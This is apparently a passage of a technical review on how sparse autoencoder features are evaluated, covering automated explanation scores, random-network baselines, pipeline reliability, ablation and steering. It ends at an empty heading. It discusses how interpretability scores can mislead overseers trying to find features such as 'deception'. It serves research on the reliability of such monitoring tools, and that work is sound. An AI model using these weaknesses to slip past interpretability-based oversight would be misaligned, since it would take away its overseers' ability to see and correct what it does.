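A similarity score gives a number without a description, and an SAE can have a million features, far too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore give this work to language models, which largely agreed with people in the intruder test. One model, the *explainer*, writes a short explanation of what a feature responds to. A second, the *judge*, reads only the explanation and predicts how the feature behaves on new texts. The usual procedure has four steps:

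1. Run the network on a large sample of text and record where the feature fires and how strongly.
2. Show the explainer some of the texts that activate the feature and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the judge the explanation and some texts that the explainer hasn't seen, and ask for predictions.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activations.

The texts in step 3 have to be new, because otherwise an explanation could score well by repeating accidental details of the examples. An explainer given only the strongest activations in step 2 tends to write an explanation that is too narrow, so some researchers sample from the whole range.

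### From simulation to detection

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. As Zhang and Wang describe it, GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation on each token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. It wrote an explanation, then used it to predict the rescaled activation on each token of new excerpts. The *simulation score* is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

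The new excerpts were either five random ones, or five random ones plus five of those that activated the neuron most strongly. A neuron that rarely fires may not fire in any of the five random excerpts, which leaves nothing to predict. Adding the strongest excerpts avoids this problem, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation on this mixed sample often does not fall when the label is wrong.

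Simulation is also slow. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed asking the judge only whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. The *detection score* measures the accuracy of the judge's answers. The test includes texts from all parts of the feature's activation range and random texts on which it does not fire. For five examples, simulation took 74 seconds and a prompt of about 24,000 tokens, while detection took 4 seconds and fewer than 800 tokens. The new method cost about $1,300 for 1.5 million features, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods using commercial models.

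The detection score ignores how strongly a feature fires and on which token. Suppose a feature fires only on the commas in sentences about France. With the explanation "sentences about France", a judge could get a perfect detection score. Paulo and colleagues also proposed *fuzzing*, which would expose this mistake. The judge is shown texts with certain tokens marked, some of them wrongly, and has to identify the correct markings. With the same explanation, it would reject the correct marks on commas, because the explanation suggests marks on words such as "Paris". Combined accuracy on detection and fuzzing had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so a feature can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

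### The score of a judge that always answers "inactive"

For SAEBench's detection score, Karvonen and colleagues have one language model write an explanation of a feature and then use it to judge which texts activate the feature. By default, the model judges 14 texts, four that activate the feature and ten random ones. The score is the share it classifies correctly.

If the feature fires rarely, probably none of the ten random texts activates it. A judge that ignores the explanation and always answers "inactive" then classifies 10 of the 14 texts correctly, for a score of 0.71. The table gives this and some other hypothetical cases, assuming that the judge applies each explanation without error and that none of the concepts occurs in the random texts.

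| Explanation | Correct answers, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge always answers "inactive") | 10 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Names one of two equally common meanings | 12 of 14 | 0.86 |
| Names the main meaning, but not one that accounts for a tenth of activating texts | 13.6 of 14 | 0.97 |
| Names both meanings of a feature with two | 14 of 14 | 1.00 |
| Names the only meaning of a feature with one | 14 of 14 | 1.00 |

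An explanation that leaves out half of what a feature responds to can still score 0.86. Leaving out a rarer meaning barely lowers the score. With only four activating texts, there is a 66% chance that none of them shows the rarer meaning, in which case the explanation gets a perfect score.

Averaging the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts removes the high floor. The judge that always answers "inactive" would then score 0.5, and the explanation that covers only one of two meanings would score 0.75. But this average, called balanced accuracy, failed the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues because it often doesn't fall when a label is too broad.

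Random texts are a poor test for explanations that are too broad. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI gave the example of a feature that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but is explained as "stop". The judge makes a mistake only if a random text contains "stop" in some other phrase. If one text in 100 does, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten random texts will, and the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. Texts that contain "stop" without activating the feature would be a better test, like the carefully chosen negatives that Gurnee and colleagues used for "social security".

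A test with only random texts would be even less informative. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so any explanation gets a perfect score if the judge answers "inactive" for every text. SAEBench avoids this by always including some activating texts. Even so, an uninformative judge scores only a little lower than a perfect one, which may partly explain why, as Karvonen and colleagues note, it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart using scores of this kind.

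### When the explanation is a list

The last two rows of the table show a deeper problem, which no choice of test texts can fix. A feature with two meanings scores as high as a feature with one if its explanation names both. Zhang and Wang extend this to a feature that responds to five unrelated concepts. If the explanation lists all five, the judge can predict the feature's activations just as well as if there were only one. The score therefore measures whether somebody can describe the feature, even if the description is a list of unrelated concepts. Zhang and Wang conclude that claims of monosemanticity that rely only on such scores lack support.

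A wider label can raise purity in the same way, but a researcher has to choose it. An explainer can widen its explanation automatically, since a list is an obvious way to describe mixed examples. Zhang and Wang add that when a feature fires often, the explainer gets more varied examples, which makes a complete list easier to write.

A feature with a low score may still have only one meaning. The mathematical feature described by Bricken and colleagues has a consistent effect on the next word, but an explainer that saw only the activating tokens might never discover what "the" and "special" have in common.

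For a single feature, a reader can check whether the things listed in the explanation are related. This doesn't help with an average over thousands of features, because nobody reads all the explanations. The check also fails when a vague phrase replaces the list, as "things to do with transforming" would for the feature that Peng and colleagues described.

One remedy is to limit the length of explanations. Zhang and Wang tell their explainer to use at most 15 words, but a list can fit within that limit. For example, "Mentions of Socrates, the city of Los Angeles, or the fronts of cars" has 13. The explainer, a small open model called Mistral 7B, also often exceeded the limit. In a test on 2,240 features from 28 SAEs, its explanations averaged 23 words when the limit was 15, 29 when it was 30, and 35 when it was 60. Accuracy on their ranking test, described below, rose from 57.3% to 58.9%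 and then 60.2%. If long lists were the main source of high scores, relaxing the limit should have raised accuracy more than it did. But short lists could still be a main source, because they fit within all three limits.

Another remedy is to replace free text with a stricter language. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues have the explainer write in a notation modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. Its basic elements are an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a category such as colours. An explanation can restrict an element to a context such as politics, put several elements in sequence, make one optional, or join alternatives with an explicit "or".

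For 100 features per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, explanations in this notation were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods of generating English explanations. Boggust and colleagues designed the notation to be precise and consistent, but its explicit "or" would also let a program find every explanation that offers alternatives and pass it to a person.

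Counting the alternatives in a pattern would not be enough to tell whether it describes one concept. A pattern for two colours joined by "and" or "or", as in "black and white", contains alternatives but describes one kind of phrase. The category element accepts any name, so an explainer could still write "transforming" there. The notation makes some lists visible, but a person still has to decide whether the items form one concept.

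### Ranking strong and weak activations

Zhang and Wang's own test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), changes which features are under test and what the judge has to predict. An ordinary average treats a feature that contributes almost nothing to the SAE's output the same as one that contributes a great deal. Zhang and Wang therefore compute each feature's *dominance*, which is its share of the total activation:

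dominance of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

If three features fire on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang rank the features by dominance, divide them into four equal groups and test 20 from each.

For each feature, passages are sorted by how strongly they activate it. The explainer sees the 20 strongest, without the activation values. The next 20 form the strong group, the 20 after those form the medium group, and the 20 weakest, which may include passages where the feature is inactive, form the weak group. The judge gets the explanation and one passage from each group, and has to rank the three by activation strength. There are six possible orders, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. The feature's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the judge gets the whole order right.

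This removes the 0.71 floor, since the feature no longer fails to fire on a large majority of the texts. It also introduces a selection effect, because a feature needs at least 80 activating passages to be included. In the typical set-up, with 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, the feature has to fire on at least one passage in 20, and a feature for deception might well fire too rarely to qualify.

Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 invented features that fire strongly on one kind of scene, moderately on a second and not at all on a third. Each feature had a correct explanation and one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A method that, like simulation, predicts strengths on a scale did so for 67, and no yes-or-no method did so for more than 22.

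The yes-or-no methods could hardly distinguish the two explanations, because both give the same answer about when the feature fires. The result shows that DAME detects errors about strength, but not that it measures monosemanticity better, since the test never compared features with one meaning to features with two. An explanation with two meanings, such as "fires strongly on cats and weakly on cars", could earn a perfect ranking score. A feature with one meaning could also score badly if nothing in a passage shows why it fires more strongly there than elsewhere.

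Zhang and Wang then applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs, testing over 28,000 features. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. They conclude that the features that contribute most are systematically less monosemantic.

The difference is small, at 2.3 percentage points or less than half a question out of 20, but it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁷). The dominant features did worse in 65% of the SAEs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The gap was wider for some designs, such as BatchTopK (5.9 points), but in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs the dominant features did slightly better. Zhang and Wang suspect that those two designs had too many features active at once for any of them to be truly dominant.

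Several checks support the direction of the effect. It remained when the researchers compared features that fire about equally often, and when they relaxed the limit on explanation length. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, which requires no judge. They scored how consistently one concept was present when a feature fired, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect consistency. The effect had the same direction, with dominant features scoring between 0.08 and 0.09 and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. But both groups scored so close to chance that the artificial SAEs may be a poor guide to real ones.

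Other results suggest the size of the effect depends on the test. On six SAEs, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which of two models wrote the explanations and which judged them. On two SAEs where DAME showed gaps of about 12 and 10 points, a yes-or-no test of the same features showed no gap. In SAEs for three larger models from the Qwen3 family, the dominant features did worse in 42%, 50% and 42% of cases, no more than expected by chance. For Gemma-2-9B, they did worse in 75% of cases.

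A researcher who plans to rely on an SAE's most active features therefore has good reason to test them separately, as Zhang and Wang recommend. But a 2.3-point difference in ranking accuracy is weak evidence that those features have more meanings. The test also doesn't detect duplicates, such as two features Zhang and Wang found that fire in different contexts but add nearly the same direction.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

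If a high score meant that an SAE had found something the network learned, SAEs trained on an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

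- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Randomized throughout:** random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- **Randomized except for the embeddings:** the same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output.
- **Before training:** the model's original random starting weights.
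- **Control:** the trained model, but with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern, as did most measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

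The smallest models were an exception. In the one with 70 million parameters, for example, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. The SAEs also grew with the models, and Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier for a judge to recognize.

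The other exception is what the features respond to. For each feature, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the first token type, p₂ the share on the second, and so on. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires only on "the" and log 8 for one that fires equally on eight different words. In the trained model, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomized versions it was generally lower and didn't rise this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

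A random network can score well with features that each fire on only one word. Such a feature has a single meaning, and a judge can easily predict when it fires. Each word starts as its own vector, and fixed random weights change that vector in a consistent way, so an SAE can still recover the word several layers later. The control destroys this consistency, and its scores fall to chance. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve the sparse structure of language or also add some of their own.

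The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, though the score may still measure whether a feature is describable. Suppose an SAE has a feature with the explanation "deception" and a high score. If an SAE trained on a randomized copy of the model had a "deception" feature that scored equally well, the original feature would probably be detecting words such as "lie" and "deceive", which would be little evidence that the model represents deception.

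A defender of SAEs could reply that an average over 100 features hides the abstract ones, which might exist only in the trained model. The entropy results support this, and Heap and colleagues agree that some features of trained models clearly come from learning. A defender could also reply that language may be a special case. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that rare words tend to correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

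Too little SAE training is a less convincing explanation, because most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens, but a smaller set trained on a billion gave similar results. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely training an SAE on a randomized network for comparison, and measuring how abstract the features are alongside the usual scores.

### How far the pipeline moves the score

Zhang and Wang's gap of 3 to 19 points, depending on the explainer and judge, came from only six SAEs. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, made the pipeline itself the object of study. They scored features from SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

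- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection that includes the SAEs' training data), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw:** they drew ten examples at random from a feature's 100 strongest, five times over.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanation.
- **Wording:** the judge saw the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

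They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a purity score from a framework called FADE, which is the average precision of the feature's activations against a judge's labels. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score varies when the pipeline changes. If every feature keeps its score, the ICC is 1. If the scores contain no stable information about the features, the ICC is around 0, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC under 0.5 as poor. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

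| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, as expected if the judge responds to meaning. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed, which weakens any conclusion based on fuzzing alone. Every score was unreliable when the corpus changed or a new sample of examples was drawn.

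Some of the instability across corpora could be real, since a feature for a programming term may behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general text. Differences between corpora also can't explain the instability across draws, which all came from the same corpus. In one case, a feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across the five draws, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. The five explanations were nearly identical, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

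The draw results may exaggerate how much luck matters. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another. These averages cover more than 200 features, so independent random sampling should move them by only a few hundredths. Something that affected all the features, perhaps the mix of held-out texts, must also have differed between the draws. The simulating model also predicts one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues had theirs predict one per token, so each correlation depends on far fewer predictions.

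A low ICC can also mean that the features' scores hardly differ. In the draw experiment on Pythia, detection scores averaged about 0.62, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 between features. When scores are this close, a little noise is enough to change their order.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared these effects with the effect of changing the SAE's design. They scored three designs for each model (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and the standard ReLU type) and estimated how much of the variance came from each source. For detection on Pythia, 60% came from the corpus, 20% from the draw, 11% from the explainer, 8% from the wording and 1% from the SAE's design. The design's share was 3% or less for seven of the eight combinations of score and model. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, for which they give 15% in one place and 11% in another. There, the design mattered about as much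 as the explainer or the wording, but much less than the corpus.

These shares are approximate. They add up to about 100% without counting the differences between features, they rely on only three designs, and the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices. Comparing the sum of four pipeline effects with a single design effect also favours the pipeline. But the corpus alone had a larger share than the design in every case, so the main finding doesn't depend on summing them.

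The finding most weakens comparisons between papers. If one team reports a detection score of 0.80 for its SAE and another reports 0.75 for a different design, the 0.05 difference could easily come from the texts they used. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the same pipeline scores every SAE. Even so, which design scored better depended on the scoring method. With everything else fixed, the largest difference between designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between the Matryoshka and standard designs on simulation. The same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

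For an overseer who needs one particular feature, the ranking of the features matters more than their average score. On Apertus-8B, when only the wording of the explanations changed, about nine of the ten best features by simulation or detection stayed the same. When the draw changed, the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity had fewer than one in common on average, about as many as two random sets of ten would. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring features from a single run is therefore choosing largely by luck.

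Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the evaluation with several draws and distrusting any score whose ICC is below 0.5 or whose top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. These steps would show whether a score is repeatable but would not catch a feature with two meanings, because an explainer could write "cat faces or car fronts" on every draw and the judge could give it the same high score each time.

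## Ablation and steering

Changing a feature while the model runs can reveal a second meaning that an explanation's score misses. If a feature represents both cats and cars, increasing its activation might make the model write about both, even if the feature's explanation mentions only cats.

### The equations

Most interventions on an SAE feature add or subtract some amount of its decoder direction. Suppose feature i has strength fᵢ on the current token and a researcher wants it to have strength α. Running the edited features through the decoder would also replace the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect copy. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by saving the copying error, x − x̂, and adding it back after the edit. Everything else cancels, which leaves

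x′ = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

*Zero ablation* sets α to 0, and *mean ablation* sets it to the feature's average over some collection of text. *Clamping* holds α at a fixed value, usually a high one. Another method ignores the current strength and adds the same amount of the decoder direction everywhere:

x′ = x + c·dᵢ

A negative c pushes in the opposite direction. Clamping and adding the direction are both forms of steering. The table compares the methods for a feature with an average strength of 0.1.

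| Intervention | Change when the feature fires at 4 | Change when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −4dᵢ | none |
| Mean ablation | −3.9dᵢ | +0.1dᵢ |
| Clamping at 10 | +6dᵢ | +10dᵢ |
| Adding 10dᵢ | +10dᵢ | +10dᵢ |
| Adding −10dᵢ | −10dᵢ | −10dᵢ |

Zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same for an SAE feature, which is off most of the time. They can differ a lot for a neuron, whose average may be far from zero. In that case the neuron may rarely be at zero, so mean ablation disturbs the model less.

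Subtracting the direction, as in the last row, is different from ablation, although papers often call it suppression. On a text where the feature is off, ablation has nothing to remove, but subtraction still changes the activations. Adding a direction bypasses the encoder, so it tests what the feature writes into the model but not when the feature fires.

### What an intervention can show

Researchers use these methods to answer three questions:

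- **Does the feature matter at all?** They check whether the model's predictions change.
- **Does it change the expected concept?** They check whether a "deception" feature makes the model write more or less about deception.
- **Does it change only that concept?** This is the selectivity of the intervention.

Only selectivity tests whether a feature has one meaning, because it measures whether an intervention changes anything besides the labelled behaviour. If a feature represented both deception and stage magic, ablating it would change the model's predictions, and steering it upward would produce more deception. Researchers would detect the mixture only if they also checked whether steering produced more text about stage magic.

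Some causal tests can be very easy to pass. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested 300 features from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because they fired more often on safety-related requests than on neutral text. Clamping any of these features changed the model's output distribution. Adding enough of any feature's decoder direction also raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. It is unlikely that all 300 features stand for refusal. Neither of the study's two controls steers along random directions, so steering strongly in any direction might have had a similar effect.

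### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the best-known test of whether steering produces the expected concept. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, they added the feature's decoder direction while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

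score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, give two examples. A model with an "alcohol" feature clamped gave the correct French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. The model with a "China" feature clamped described Beijing when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. Its ratings were 2, 0 and 1, so the score was 0, although the ordinary average of the ratings is 1.

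Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions, and reported the score on five others. These are the averages over the four layers for some of the methods:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting (telling the model to include the concept) | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
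| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The difference-in-means direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE features with only 144 example texts per concept.

The descriptions are part of the problem. Wu and colleagues point out that they tend to name particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. As a partial remedy, they picked the feature that best separated labelled texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the AUC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

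The steering score falls if a feature makes the answer irrelevant or garbled. It does not fall if the feature also adds other concepts, provided the text remains fluent and relevant. The invented weekday feature, which also adds the language of office email, could therefore score 2 out of 2 on suitable instructions. AxBench measures whether a feature is useful for controlling the output, not whether it has one meaning.

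### What changed in the 2026 reply

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that SAE features steer much better when researchers choose the features and labels differently. They changed several things at once:

- **Labels.** They used the tags that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", in place of descriptions written by a language model. They matched tags to features with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare, so that common and rare tags are comparable.
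- **Selection.** They required at least 50 posts per tag, dropped features that scored low on a separate measure of effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.
- **Strength.** They clamped the features instead of adding the direction, and tuned the strength for each pair on 20 instructions.
- **SAEs.** They used sparser ones, with an L0 of about 10, though their own comparison suggests that this made little difference.

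They present tuning each feature separately as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The actual difference in tuning may therefore be the larger number of instructions.

With tags from several of the forums, SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds for difference in means but not for prompting, the simplest baseline. The comparison with LoRA also favors the SAE features. LoRA was scored on the original concepts, and prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier.

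Jørgensen and Hansen answer that easier labels can't explain the whole improvement. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering scored almost as well as prompting, whereas with the old descriptions it had scored far lower. They also found that the selected features steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions. But the method did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well.

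The two results are compatible because AxBench sampled concepts from a large list of published descriptions, while the reply tested a small number of the best matches. Some SAE features reliably produce the concept in their label, but an overseer who picks a feature by its published description should not expect it to do so.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Measuring selectivity requires a list of things that an intervention should leave unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses attributes of cities, such as country, continent and language, along with attributes of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

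Their method works by transplanting values. The researchers first run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the values of the features that supposedly represent the continent. Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and insert Tokyo's values. If the features represent the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". With the same transplant, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Two scores measure this:

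cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer switches to the other city's

isolation = share of prompts about the other attributes where the answer stays the same

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. Suppose that after the transplant the model answers "Asia" 80% of the time, keeps the language 90% of the time and keeps the country 50% of the time. The cause score is 0.80, the isolation score is 0.70 (the average of 0.90 and 0.50), and the overall score is 0.75.

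The 50% for country may not be due to a flaw in the features, because a city can't be in both Asia and France. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate in Llama 2 7B, as were latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods did poorly on these pairs, even the ones trained to keep attributes apart. Low isolation can therefore reflect how the model stores related facts.

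On cities and other entities that had not appeared in training, the SAE scored 48.6% and the best supervised method scored 60.1%. These scores average cause and isolation. The test uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would score 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, for an average of about 50%. The SAE therefore scored no better than leaving the model alone. The separate scores are more informative than the average, because an average near 50% doesn't show whether the intervention changed anything. The SAE was at a disadvantage, however, because Huang and colleagues did not correct for its copying error, which can spoil any answer.

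SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL in which Karvonen and colleagues train a mask to choose which SAE features to transplant. Scores on this version are higher. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736 for one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The names of the scores vary between papers. Chanin calls the isolation score "disentangle" and the combined score "isolation".

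Both versions move a group of features at once. In the original tests, the group ranged from about 1% to about half of the available features, and larger groups generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores. A good result shows that some combination of features separates the continent from the language, but it doesn't show that any one feature does.

A combination of enough features can work even if the features are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training still scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL. An earlier test, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), was better at distinguishing random SAEs from ordinary ones. The model had to finish a sentence with the right one of two names, and researchers edited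 two, four or six features to change its answer. SAEs with random decoder directions did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same task, but as well as SAEs trained on general text, which are the kind an overseer would normally have.

For concepts without a table of facts, researchers can steer on texts where the description predicts no effect. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this with SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature's automatic description was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but pushing it down also made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. Pushing down another feature, described as "references to coffee", made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Both features appear to respond to a string of letters, and these interventions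 show that they also affect whether the model writes it. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### The same feature at several strengths

Researchers often check a description by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this test fills only one cell of a larger grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths, and the rows are a single feature, several features together, and a random direction.

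They asked three small chat models open questions, such as what fascinates them, and found that the answers used a narrow vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B, it came from philosophy of mind. They then looked for SAE features that fired more on these answers than on other answers or practical texts such as recipes. One was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because its strongest examples typically began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions".

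If that label were right, strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The researchers tried five strengths and collected 96 answers at each to questions such as "Are you sentient?" The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer, the share that a standard check flagged as broken, and how varied the vocabulary was compared with unsteered answers.

| Strength | Disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Variety |
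|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% | 10% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 73% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 1.00 |
| +500 | 34% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1000 | 0% | 2% | 0.16 |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." But most of these answers soon became repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

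A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Steering it at a strength of −200 raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6% to 100% and left the text almost as varied as before. The share with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, so more than half of the answers had both the disclaimer and the new voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's description of the new voice as replacing the disclaimer is therefore only partly true.

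A fall at high strength can result from broken answers rather than a change in the effect. For another Qwen feature, philosophical vocabulary almost disappeared at +1000, but 89% of the answers at that strength were broken. For a third feature, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 50% to 99% at +500 and stayed high, as expected if the label is correct.

These results show that testing a feature at one steering strength is not enough to confirm its label, but they are weaker evidence that the disclaimer feature has two meanings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also gave four of the feature's strongest examples to a language model that did not know the label. In two separate runs, the model described the feature as introspective reflection. Reflecting on one's own mind could include both denying having one and contemplating it, so the feature could have one broad meaning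 and a label that is too narrow. The "we" voice in Gemma is harder to explain this way.

### Three features together

Two more Qwen features had labels related to philosophy of mind and wonder. Their decoder directions were nearly at right angles to each other and to the disclaimer feature's. When the researchers pushed any one of the three features to −500, practical answers, such as a recipe for tomato soup, stayed readable. When they pushed all three to −500 together, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

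Three steering interventions together change the activations more than one does, which could fully explain the result. To test this, the researchers compared conditions that distorted the activations by about the same amount. Each condition made the activation vector roughly one and a half times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees.

| Condition | Strength | Answers with invented codes | Flagged as broken | Variety |
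|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features together | −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone | −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

The trio produced invented codes far more often than random directions did. The gap between the trio and the single feature is less certain, since their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Invented codes are also the kind of damage the trio happened to cause, and the random directions did worse on the standard check for broken text. Five other groups of three features, matched for size and overlap, produced no invented codes in 360 answers, but the check flagged between 8% and 54% of their text.

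Gemma provides stronger evidence that feature directions break more answers than random ones, because the standard check also shows the difference there. Steering three features at +200 each broke 58% of practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matching size. A single feature at +200 broke none, but the three features together made a push of about 345, and a single feature at +400 broke 39%. At the negative end in Llama, three features broke 21%, one feature at the same total size broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. Much of the difference between steering one feature and steering three therefore comes from the size of the push, though the difference between feature directions and random ones is better supported.

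Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret the Qwen result as compensation, meaning that when one feature is missing, the others make up for it. Compensation can make an ablated feature seem unimportant when the model merely has a substitute. However, this experiment tests for compensation imperfectly. The researchers chose features that fire more on introspective answers than on practical ones, so there should be little to remove in a recipe. Subtracting 500 units of each direction also pushed the activations far past zero. Setting all three features to zero would test more directly whether recipes depend on them.

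### Broken text that passed the checks

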